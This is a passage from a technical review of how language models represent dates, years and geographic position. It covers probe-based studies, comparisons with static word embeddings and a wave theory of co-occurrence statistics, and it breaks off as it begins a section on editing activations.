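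Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare candidate shapes. A researcher chooses a shape, such as a line or circle, and calculates the distance $d_{ij}$ that it implies for every pair of dates. The method then finds the linear projection $W$ of the activations $x_i$ that best reproduces those distances, and scores it on held-out dates:

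$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

Tiblias and colleagues scored how well different shapes fit representations of days of the year, times of day, durations, frequencies and historical events in models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. A lower score means a better fit. Different quantities had different shapes, which were stable across models, and days of the year formed a clear circle. Competing shapes often had similar scores, so the researchers added significance tests. Their sentences gave a day and month but no year, so the circle puts 31 December beside 1 January but doesn't show which year that January belongs to.

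### Whether hours fill the space between days

A model could arrange the seven days of the week in a circle without representing the times between them. To test whether Mistral 7B's circle is continuous, Engels and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The representation of the early phrase shifted towards Monday and that of the late phrase towards Wednesday, which they took as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

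In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The activations moved in the same directions as before, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted the activations by similar amounts.

We can use these figures to check whether the circle is continuous at midnight. All the clock times on Monday fit within about 13° of the circle, but the latest time on Monday and the earliest on Tuesday are at least 32° apart. If the circle were continuous, a whole day would cover about 51° and there would be no jump at midnight.

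In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lies outside the plane that contains the weekday circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation along the circle, halfway towards the next day, the model's prediction of an unstated hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model apparently stores the day and the hour as separate values.

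They also collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday name. At first the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. Removing this shared shift left seven separate clusters.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's answers changed smoothly as researchers moved its activations around a curve fitted through the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes only when they intervened close to the output. At an early layer, the answers barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Weekday names are separate words with nothing between them, however, so this result may not carry over to years, or to dates that a model recalls.

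### The last day of 1999

A boundary test compares a short interval that crosses the end of a unit of time, such as a day, year or century, with an interval of the same length that doesn't. Suppose a model stores the time of year as an angle on a circle of radius 1 and the year on a separate axis, where one year is one unit long. In a continuous code, the position on the axis is the exact date, so 1 July 1999 is at about 1999.5. In a labelled code, every day of 1999 is at 1999. The table gives the straight-line distances between pairs of dates.

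| Pair of dates | Days apart | Continuous code | Labelled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 31 December 1999 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 January and 31 December 1999 | 364 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 July 1999 and 1 January 2000 | 184 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| 1 January 1999 and 1 January 2000 | 365 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The labelled code puts 31 December 1999 next to 1 January 1999 and far from 1 January 2000. The continuous code gets both right, but it still puts 1 January 2000 closer to 1 January 1999 than to 1 July 1999. Raw distances between activations therefore can't measure elapsed time when the code includes a cycle, so it is better to compare dates decoded by a probe.

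R² would miss the fault in the labelled code. If $Y$ is the year and $f$ the fraction of it that has passed, the best linear probe predicts

$$\hat{t} = Y + \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\sin(2\pi f) .$$

The probe's R² is above 0.9999 for dates spread over a century, but it places 31 December 1999 at about 1999.5 and the next day at about 2000.5, a jump of a full year. Its predictions also move backwards from January to March and from October to December, which is offset by moving forwards too fast from March to October.

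An interval test checks whether decoded dates reflect group labels, such as the month, decade or century, by dividing the decoded length of an interval by its true length. The ratio should be close to 1 whether 20 days fall in one month or two, five years in one decade or two, and 50 years in one century or two. Ratios that are low within groups and high across their boundaries suggest that group labels are affecting the decoded dates. The probe's training data should leave out dates near the tested boundaries, or the probe can learn to compensate there.

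Written dates need an extra control because their text also changes at month and year boundaries. From 31 October to 1 November 1999, the day and month change. From 31 December 1998 to 1 January 1999, one digit of the year also changes, and from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, all four do. A jump that appears only in the last case comes from the digits rather than from the end of the year.

None of the studies described here compares 31 December 1999 with 1 January 2000, or measures equal intervals within and across months, decades and centuries. The closest result is the gap at midnight in Gupta and colleagues' data. Tiblias and colleagues' method could be used to make the comparison directly, by testing whether the distances of the continuous code or those of the labelled code fit the representations better.

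### A time axis built from the news

Feuerstein and colleagues tested order at the scale of years with the method they had applied to longitude, this time building the axis from pairs of early and late texts, called seeds. With three seed pairs and State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, Kendall's τ was 0.79 for the embedding model voyage-lite-01 and 0.59 for ada-002. For speeches by Democratic presidents alone, ada-002 scored higher, with 0.80 compared with 0.71 for voyage-lite-01.

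Their finer test used the world section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025. They averaged the embeddings of each day's headlines and subtitles to get one vector per day. They then chose seeds in three ways:

- the first and last days of the period
- random days, with the earlier half as early seeds and the later half as late seeds
- random days assigned to the two halves regardless of date, as a control

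Both methods that preserved date order recovered the order of the days well, and sorted random days did best when there were enough seeds. When Feuerstein and colleagues cut the archive into windows and built an axis for each, longer windows gave a better order than shorter ones. An axis built from seeds close to the target dates ordered those dates better than an axis for the whole period. But no axis extended reliably to dates earlier or later than its seeds. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the recovered time is a local ordering tied to the events of the period, not a universal axis.

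A model of drifting news topics shows how little this requires. Suppose a day's average embedding $x_t$ is the previous day's plus a random step in $D$ dimensions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each. No part of the vector stores the date. If the axis runs from day 0 to day $T$, the expected score of a later day $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t - x_0)\cdot(x_T - x_0)\right] = D\sigma^2\min(t, T) .$$

The scores rise steadily from day 0 to day $T$, so the days are ordered correctly. After day $T$ the expected score stays flat, because the later steps are unrelated to the axis. The axis therefore interpolates but does not extrapolate, as Feuerstein and colleagues observed.

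Adding unrelated variation for each day's stories reproduces their other results. For days $m$ apart, the difference in score relative to this variation is proportional to $m/\sqrt{T}$. A longer window contains days that are further apart, so $m$ grows with $T$ and the order improves. If the target days stay the same and only the axis gets longer, $m$ is fixed and the order gets worse, which explains the advantage of local axes.

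Feuerstein and colleagues say that topic drift could explain their results, as could changes in jargon and grammar. When they masked years, events and people's names, some temporal signal remained, though they call this finding preliminary. A headline about a lockdown or an invasion still has a recognisable topic without any names. Their results are therefore at least as good evidence of local order in the news as of a local representation of time in the models.

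Three experiments could separate the explanations. A researcher could use an axis built from world news to rank sports reports or speeches from the same years, which should work if the embeddings share a representation of time across subjects. A second experiment could put a false date at the top of an article and check whether its position on the axis follows the date or the content. A third could compare news from before and after a model's training data ends. The model can't have learned when the later events happened, so if it orders them as well as the earlier ones, the order probably comes from the text.

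### Years compressed around the present

Even a timeline with every year in the right order can have the wrong spacing. *The Other Mind* asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, about a million pairs, and found that larger models rated years as more alike the further they were from the present. It compared three explanations of the ratings: the difference between the logarithms of the years, the number of digits that have to change to turn one year into the other, and a distance measured from a reference year $R$. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of $R$, this last distance is

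$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \left|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\right| ,$$

and for years on opposite sides the logarithms are added. The study fixed $R$ at 2025 for every model. The next table gives the R² of each explanation for five of the larger models. In the final column, the prompt called the same values numbers instead of years.

| Model | Logarithm of the year | Digits changed | Distance from 2025 | Distance from 2025, as numbers |
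|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Distance from 2025 best explained the ratings of years in six of the 12 models. But in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B it explained the ratings of plain numbers better than those of years, so a good fit is not specific to time. The number of changed digits explained the ratings nearly as well in several models, and best in two Qwen models. The change from 1999 to 2000 is therefore an especially awkward boundary to test with written years, because all four digits change.

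The study also examined individual neurons in the ten open models. It selected neurons that responded much more strongly to digits labelled as a year than to the same digits labelled as a number, which were between 0.67% and 1.71% of the total. In larger models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards the past and future. For each layer, the study then fitted

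$$\text{activation} = \alpha\log|2025 - x| + \beta$$

to the response to year $x$. The strongest reported fit was in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, with an R² of 0.756 for past years.

The logarithmic fit is weaker evidence of a logarithmic relationship than it appears. Even if activation rose linearly with distance from 2025, the logarithmic formula would reach an R² of 0.77 for the years from 1525 to 2024. The plotted curves for the largest models look compressed, but a fair test would also fit a straight line and compare the two on held-out years.

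If the compression is real, it would distort a linear probe's dates in a recognisable way. Suppose that a model stores exactly $\log(2025 - x)$, without noise, and a probe learns to predict $x$ from it using dates spread evenly over the last 1,000 years. The best linear fit is

$$\hat{x} = 2025 - 750 - 250\ln\frac{2025 - x}{1000} .$$

| True year | Predicted year | Error | Shift in prediction per true year |
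|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2426 | 411 years too late | 25 years |
| 1925 | 1851 | 74 years too early | 2.5 years |
| 1775 | 1622 | 153 years too early | 1 year |
| 1525 | 1448 | 77 years too early | 0.5 years |
| 1275 | 1347 | 72 years too late | 0.33 years |
| 1025 | 1275 | 250 years too late | 0.25 years |

The probe puts every date in the right order and has an R² of 0.75, but it places 2005 and 2015 173 years apart, and 1025 and 1035 only two and a half years apart. If the activations were noisy, the probe would still recover the order of dates within a recent decade, but not within a decade from distant centuries.

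Compression produces errors that run from too late to too early and back to too late as the dates go further back. Averaging a probe's signed errors by century would reveal this pattern in the list of historical figures, and refitting the probe to $\log(2025 - x)$ should then remove it. *The Other Mind* used written years, so its results don't show that names of people have the same compression.

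### Date formats and tokens

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) studied how a date's written form affects what a model can do with it. They selected 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events from three existing datasets and translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote each question in four date formats per language, including some that use Islamic or Chinese lunar dates. A fragmentation score measures how badly a model's tokens break up the parts of a date. For example, Gemma 3 splits 2034 into four digits in every language, but it also splits the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces.

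For each year from 1990 to 2024, they averaged the activations over several prompts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the year from these averages, and trained similar probes for the month and day. They call the probes' R² "temporal linearity". The table gives correlations across models.

| Language | Temporal linearity and accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
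| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

In Hausa and Arabic, fragmentation was the better predictor of accuracy in date arithmetic, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.89, compared with −0.17 in English. A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same split between languages, but two languages are a small sample of those with little training text.

The year probe predicted accuracy best, and the month and day probes were weaker and less consistent. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models represent months and days less robustly. However, they fitted a straight line to all three, and months may lie on a circle. A circular probe would show whether the representation of months is weak or a line is the wrong shape for it.

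Their approach can also be used to test a boundary at the scale of years. It treats the difference between the average activations of consecutive years as a step along a path. A researcher could compare the length and direction of the step from 1999 to 2000 with those of the other 33 steps.

A date's format determines which unit comes last. "2023-07-03" ends with the day and "3 July 2023" ends with the year, so their last tokens aren't comparable. Adding a full stop to every date and probing that token would avoid this.

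### Reading a date and recalling one

Much of the evidence on fine scales comes from dates that appear in the prompt. If the activations store the digits of a year separately, a linear probe can multiply them by 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, add the results, and recover the year perfectly at every scale, even if the model doesn't represent a timeline. Recalling when an unnamed event happened and working out the date of an undated news story are each different tasks.

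| Input | Task for the model | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 9:00 on Monday" | Read the time | Gupta and colleagues |
| A written year | Read the year | *The Other Mind* |
| "2023-07-03" | Read the date | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Headlines from one day | Infer the date from the content | Feuerstein and colleagues |
| "the day Pius X became Pope" | Recall the date | Tiblias and colleagues |
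| The name of a historical figure | Recall the date of death | Gurnee and Tegmark |

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, give some idea of how recall works over a single decade. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates one part of a model's layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, they found features that respond to particular years or overlapping runs of years between 2015 and 2024, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. People, places and events from a period activated that period's features, while inputs with no particular period didn't. Qwen3-4B behaved similarly, but Llama 3.2 1B only to a limited extent. The feature descriptions depend on an outside database, and Gemini 3 supplied the test items.

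These overlapping features resemble the hierarchy of membership features proposed for places. Neighbouring years share some of them, which would be enough for a probe to recover the order of the years. The breaks would then fall at major events rather than at the ends of years, so a boundary test for recalled dates should also include dates such as the start of the pandemic.

Large prediction errors limit what such a test can detect, but there are enough historical figures to run one at the scale of centuries. Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.78 implies a typical error of about 210 years. With 350 people who died in the 1890s and 350 who died in the 1900s, the difference between the groups' average predicted dates would have a standard error of about 16 years. That difference should be about 10 years if the model represents a continuous timeline, and about 100 years if it represents only the century.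 Comparing the 1840s with the 1850s provides a control, where a continuous timeline would again give a difference of about 10 years but century labels would give zero. Cross-validation can supply a held-out prediction for every person, and a newer model with smaller errors would make the test more sensitive.

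## Comparing the result with what word statistics alone provide

Text about a Norwegian town tends to mention fjords, kroner and Oslo, and text about a medieval bishop tends to mention popes and crusades. A record of which words appear together might therefore be enough to recover a rough map or timeline. Probing static embeddings tests this, because they are little more than such a record. If probes on static embeddings score as well as probes on a language model at some scale, the model's score at that scale isn't evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

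### Running the control

The researcher replaces each name's activation with a static vector and changes nothing else. For "Canary Islands", the static vector is usually the average of the vectors for "canary" and "islands".

1. Keep only names with at least one word in the static vocabulary, and score every method on the same names.
2. Fit the same ridge probe on the same training names, and choose the penalty in the same way.
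3. Compute R², the within-group correlation, the median error and the block-holdout scores for both probes.
4. Resample whole countries or centuries and recalculate the difference between the two probes each time. The two probes share the same difficult names, so separate confidence intervals for each score would be a poor guide to the difference.

Vector size explains little of any gap in R² between probes on static word vectors and probes on Llama-2's activations. A Llama-2-7B activation contains 4,096 numbers, while a static vector usually contains 300, so the probe on Llama-2 has more features to use. But cutting Llama-2's activations to 300 components barely lowers that probe's R².

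Averaging also ignores word order, and "canary" has the same vector whether it refers to the islands or the bird. As Barenholtz stresses, static embeddings therefore give a lower bound on what word associations can provide.

### Early results with small models

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues compared static embeddings from Word2Vec with GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. Word2Vec learns vectors by predicting which words appear close together, while BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in masked words. They tested the models on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The table gives the average error in city coordinates for a linear probe and a small neural network, and the accuracy of a classifier that decides whether two countries share a border.

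| Model | Linear probe | Neural probe | Border accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 km | 2,612 km | 85% |
| BERT | 3,780 km | 4,195 km | 86% |
| BERT, large | 3,077 km | 3,315 km | 87% |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 4,613 km | 81% |

When Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the linear probe's error rose to about 6,900 km, so every model contained some geographic information. But only the large BERT model beat Word2Vec with a linear probe, and none did with a neural probe. GPT-2, the only one of the six models that predicts the next word as current language models do, came last. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as fairly accurate by continent but not precise. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, which suggested that scale would help. These models are now of historical interest, and Llama-2 later beat static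 embeddings by a wide margin.

### Static scores for places and historical figures

Barenholtz ran the control on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. Averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, depending on the embeddings. fastText, a successor to Word2Vec, scored highest on both. The words in a name alone therefore account for about half the variance in these targets.

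The language models' input vectors, averaged over all the tokens in a name, do about as well as static embeddings (for Llama-2, 0.53 on latitude, 0.60 on longitude and 0.52 on year of death). Llama-2's additional accuracy must therefore come from processing in its layers, not from better token vectors.

The layers can work out which place or person a name refers to. To find out how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The vector reflects the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate vectors, so the probe's input already identifies the right one. Article vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the next two tables compare methods on those names only.

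| Places | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

| Historical figures | R², year of death | Within-century correlation | Median error |
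|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 years |

Much of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from identifying which place or person is meant. For dates, the article vectors and Llama-2 are statistically indistinguishable on R². The comparison isn't fair, though, because Llama-2 has to infer the identity from the name, and the datasets also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz calls the article vectors an existence proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance once the identity is known.

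### Words that track longitude

The name "Canary Islands" doesn't contain a longitude, so the probe must use indirect clues. To look for them, Barenholtz took 15,923 common words and measured the similarity between each word's GloVe vector and the averaged vector of each place name. He then correlated each word's similarity scores with the places' longitudes and latitudes.

Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Names of western places were closer to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim", and names of southern places to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". The correlations between location and closeness to a word reached 0.45. These words had the most extreme correlations among nearly 16,000, so they illustrate the kind of clue available but don't show that any one word matters.

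British spelling helps predict a place's longitude because it appears in text about Britain, India and Australia but not in text about the United States. It separates the Americas from much of the rest of the world, but it doesn't show which of two Indian towns is further east.

Country names account for more of the geographic signal than most other words, but not all of it. Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by 68 country names from the GloVe vectors, which lowered the probe's R² by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude. Removing directions for similar random words lowered it by 0.032 and 0.055. Words such as "north" and "east" mattered no more than random ones. Most of the signal remained after each removal, so it must be spread over many kinds of word.

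### How much of the transformer's gain is coarse sorting

Barenholtz concludes that the language models improve on static embeddings mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. One would expect richer word associations to improve this kind of sorting.

Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.41 above GloVe's. Most of that gain has to come from something other than detail within countries, because perfect detail of that kind would add only 0.04 to the score of a predictor that already gave each place its country's mean latitude. The result would therefore look much the same if Llama-2 had also learned a good deal of local geography.

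The article vectors close about three-quarters of the latitude gap in R² between GloVe and Llama-2, but only 38% of the gap in median error. Llama-2's typical prediction for a place is three times as close. Even so, its median error of 760 km is wider than many countries, so much of this precision is at the scale of telling neighbouring countries apart.

To test for finer detail, we can compare each method's within-country correlation with the one the blur formula predicts for an equally inaccurate continuous map. The prediction assumes that countries account for the same share of variance among these names as in the larger test set.

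| | Observed, latitude / longitude | Expected from blur alone |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.46 |

GloVe has about a third of the local order of a continuous map with the same error, which is consistent with a signal that comes mainly from national vocabulary. Llama-2, compared with a map matched to its own error, has about three-quarters for latitude and half for longitude. If Llama-2 were better than GloVe only at identifying countries, these fractions would be lower than GloVe's.

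Barenholtz also tested how much the two kinds of representation share by removing from Llama-2's activations everything a linear map could predict from static word vectors. This removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random parts of the same size had almost no effect, so most of the global position the probe recovers overlaps with word statistics.

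Within countries, the order that the probe recovers overlaps less with what averaged static word vectors predict. With country membership removed and the probe refitted, Llama-2's within-country correlations are 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors predict beyond country membership lowers them to 0.46 and 0.39. The share of within-country variance that the probe can explain, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 30% to 21% for latitude and from 28% to 15% for longitude. The word vectors therefore account for less than half of the local order in latitude and about half of it in longitude. For dates, they account for nearly all of the weak order within centuries, where the correlation drops from 0.13 to 0.03.

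Refitting the static probes after removing country membership would help, especially the probe on article vectors. A global probe underuses local order in Llama-2's activations, and it may do the same with static vectors. Barenholtz doesn't report this test, so Llama-2's local advantage over a strong static baseline could be smaller than it appears from the published correlations.

For dates, article vectors match Llama-2 on a random split, but in block holdouts, where whole periods are missing from training, their R² is −0.27, compared with 0.19 for Llama-2 and −0.11 for GloVe. The article vectors apparently depend more on the vocabulary of particular periods, while something in Llama-2's activations carries over better to unseen periods. Llama-2 has no such advantage for places, since every method fails on continents missing from training.

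This comparison covers only Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Nobody appears to have published it for a newer model. Only the activations would need to change, since the static vectors and code are public.

### How word statistics could produce a continuous map

A good static score doesn't by itself favour group membership over continuous position, because word statistics could produce either. The wave theory of Karkada and colleagues shows how they could produce a continuous map.

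The theory starts from the probability $P_{ij}$ that words $i$ and $j$ appear within a short distance of each other in text, and the probability $P_i$ of each word alone. If the words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. The co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} .$$

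In the co-occurrence matrix, a pair of words that appears together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1, and an unrelated pair has an entry of 0. Earlier work showed that embeddings like Word2Vec's approximately store this matrix's main eigenvectors. An eigenvector has one value per word, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it. Each main eigenvector becomes one principal component of the embeddings, and its eigenvalue sets how much the embeddings vary along that component.

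Translation symmetry is the theory's assumption that $M^{\star}_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two words in time or space. January and February, for example, should have the same entry as July and August. Shifting every date on a loop by the same amount therefore leaves the matrix unchanged. Its eigenvectors are waves because a shifted sine wave is still a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength.

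In text from Wikipedia, co-occurrence among months and years falls off roughly exponentially with distance. On a scale where a closed loop runs from −1 to 1, the kernel, or fall-off with distance $\Delta$, is

$$C(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/\sigma} ,$$

with extra terms for going round the loop more than once and with $\sigma$ as the kernel width. A wave's variance is the square of its size, so for the wave that repeats $n$ times around the loop it is proportional to

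$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2} .$$

### A loop with kernel width 0.5

The days of the year are an example of such a loop. The loop has length 2, so a width of $\sigma = 0.5$ is a quarter of a year, and the association between two dates falls by almost two-thirds for every three months between them. The formula gives variances of 0.288, 0.092, 0.043 and 0.025 for the first four waves. The first wave, which repeats every year, has about 12 times the variance of the fourth, which repeats every three months.

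The next table gives the share of the squared distance between two dates' embeddings that comes from these long waves.

| Time between the dates | First wave | First four waves together |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 76% | 87% |
| One month | 14% | 59% |
| One week | 3% | 14% |
| One day | 0.4% | 2% |

Dates half a year apart differ mainly in the strongest wave, while dates a day apart differ mainly in many weak ones. If noise affects every direction equally, it takes much less noise to hide the difference between Monday and Tuesday of the same week than to hide the difference between summer and winter.

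For a timeline whose ends don't meet, the waves have slightly different lengths, but the variance formula is the same. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a linear probe using only the slowest wave can reach an R² of 0.92 for evenly spread dates. The score is high because the probe gets the overall direction right, but the wave reverses direction near the ends, so the probe reverses the order of dates within roughly the first and last sixths of the timeline.

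### How the error falls as a probe gets more components

To recover the date on a loop, a linear probe has to build a straight line out of waves:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right) .$$

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in $x$, the first four for 87% and the first ten for 94%. After $n$ waves, about $0.6/n$ of the variance remains. Much of the remaining error is at the seam, where the target jumps from 1 to −1.

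Karkada and colleagues found the same rate in Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. A map needs more components because most of its waves run diagonally. Only waves that run exactly north to south help a probe predict latitude, and the number of these among $r$ components is proportional to $\sqrt{r}$.

The ridge penalty suppresses the short waves further. In the example, a penalty that halves the weight on the fourth wave lowers the weight on the first by only 8%, so the penalty is worth recording for both the static and the activation probes.

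### Why the circle of months survives deletion

The map may not depend on sentences that mention two places or dates together. Karkada and colleagues tested this with months by setting every entry of $M^{\star}$ for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between the months' vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

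Word statistics reflect the order of the months because other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Two months with similar neighbouring words get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't, because they aren't seasonal.

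The result also follows from the sizes involved. The vocabulary has 25,000 words, so $M^{\star}$ has 625 million entries, and the deletion changes at most 144 of them. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the deletion stays the same, so with enough seasonal words the main components barely change.

The argument holds better for long waves than for short ones, because short waves have smaller eigenvalues and the same deletion disturbs them more. Words like "ski" also identify a season rather than a week, so few of them help recover fine position. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a similar argument applies to geography, but they didn't run the deletion on place names. Deleting every sentence that mentions two towns and then measuring within-country order would show whether local detail depends on such sentences more than the broad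 layout does.

### Where real geography breaks the symmetry

Even in the original study, historical years deviate slightly from the symmetry, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve of years has kinks at both. There are stronger reasons to expect deviations for places.

- **Borders.** Two towns 50 km apart in the same country share a government, a football league and a railway company. Two towns 50 km apart on either side of a border often don't.
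- **Languages and history.** Britain and Australia share spelling, sport and institutions from opposite sides of the globe, and Portugal and Brazil share a language. The British spellings that track longitude are associations of this kind, and they don't depend on distance.
- **Prominence.** Text often mentions London with New York because both are financial centres, whereas two distant villages rarely appear together.
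- **Uneven spacing and edges.** Places cluster in some regions and are absent from the oceans. In simulated grids, Karkada and colleagues found that the embeddings reproduced the centre faithfully but distorted the edges.

Their own geographic test covered only the 48 contiguous US states, which share a country and a main language, so it couldn't show the effect of national borders or languages. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

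A small calculation shows how borders could change the result. If the loop from the worked example is divided into 20 equal groups, two names in the same group might get extra co-occurrence equal to a quarter of what names at the same point have. Taken alone, this extra term adds one membership feature per group, each about as strong as the fourth wave's sine or cosine and stronger than every shorter wave. Word statistics could therefore produce a mixed code, with long waves for the broad layout, membership features for countries, and local position in directions that noise and a ridge penalty suppress first. This would fit Llama-2's within-country order, which is real but weaker than pure blur would give.

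### Chords, the night sky and other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory from loops and grids to other kinds of symmetry. If a set of transformations leaves a family's co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the mathematics of those transformations determines the shape of the embeddings. The paper's musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Moving all chords up by the same interval, or swapping major and minor by inversion, leaves the statistics roughly unchanged. The theory then predicts interlocking circles of major and minor chords, and the learned embeddings match closely.

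Places on a map lie on a sphere, where the symmetry is rotation. The waves are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a globe. They come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on, from coarse to fine. The first block is the three globe coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, so a probe for these coordinates would need only the three coarsest components. Longitude in degrees would need many more because it jumps where it wraps around.

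Storan and colleagues looked for these blocks in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected for 188 objects in the night sky. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), components 1 to 4 mostly matched the first block and components 5 to 8 the second, and the third block came next. One of the first four components mainly separated stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had the blocks in the same order. This is the best evidence so far that language models newer than Llama-2 store coarse and fine position as the theory predicts.

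The link to word statistics is weaker. Storan and colleagues started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which word co-occurrence already correlated with the true angles between objects. Embeddings from these books put 39 objects in roughly the right places on the sphere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the language model. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with the angles. Their simulations suggest that matching the model's accuracy would take 32 to 64 times as much text like these star guides. A large model may well have been trained on that much, but because the books were selected for this correlation, the results can't show that word statistics in ordinary text encode the positions of objects in the sky.

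Storan and colleagues say that many families of words will have no such symmetry, and that the assumption that a theory of word embeddings applies to language-model activations needs testing. They also provide a simple way to measure how well a symmetry holds. For the months of the year, they replaced each co-occurrence value with the average over all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variation.

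The same check would work for places on Earth, though neither paper includes it. A researcher could sort pairs of towns by distance, replace each co-occurrence value with the average for its distance, and record how much variation this explains. Using separate averages for pairs in the same country and pairs in different countries would show how much more variation borders explain. If the increase is small, word statistics alone could support a single map at every scale from towns to continents. A large increase would mean that even a perfect record of word associations reflects countries more than the distances between their towns.

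## Testing whether the model uses the map at both scales

A probe can show that an activation contains a place's position, but not that later layers use it. The model could answer questions about countries from membership features alone, without turning them into a longitude. It may also use its information about countries but not its information about where towns lie within them.

To test whether the model uses the map, a researcher edits the activation and checks which of the model's answers change. Editing the represented country and the represented position within it separately shows whether the model uses both as parts of one map.

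### Changing one scale at a time

Take a prompt that mentions Lyon. The researcher can change the country by swapping average activations:

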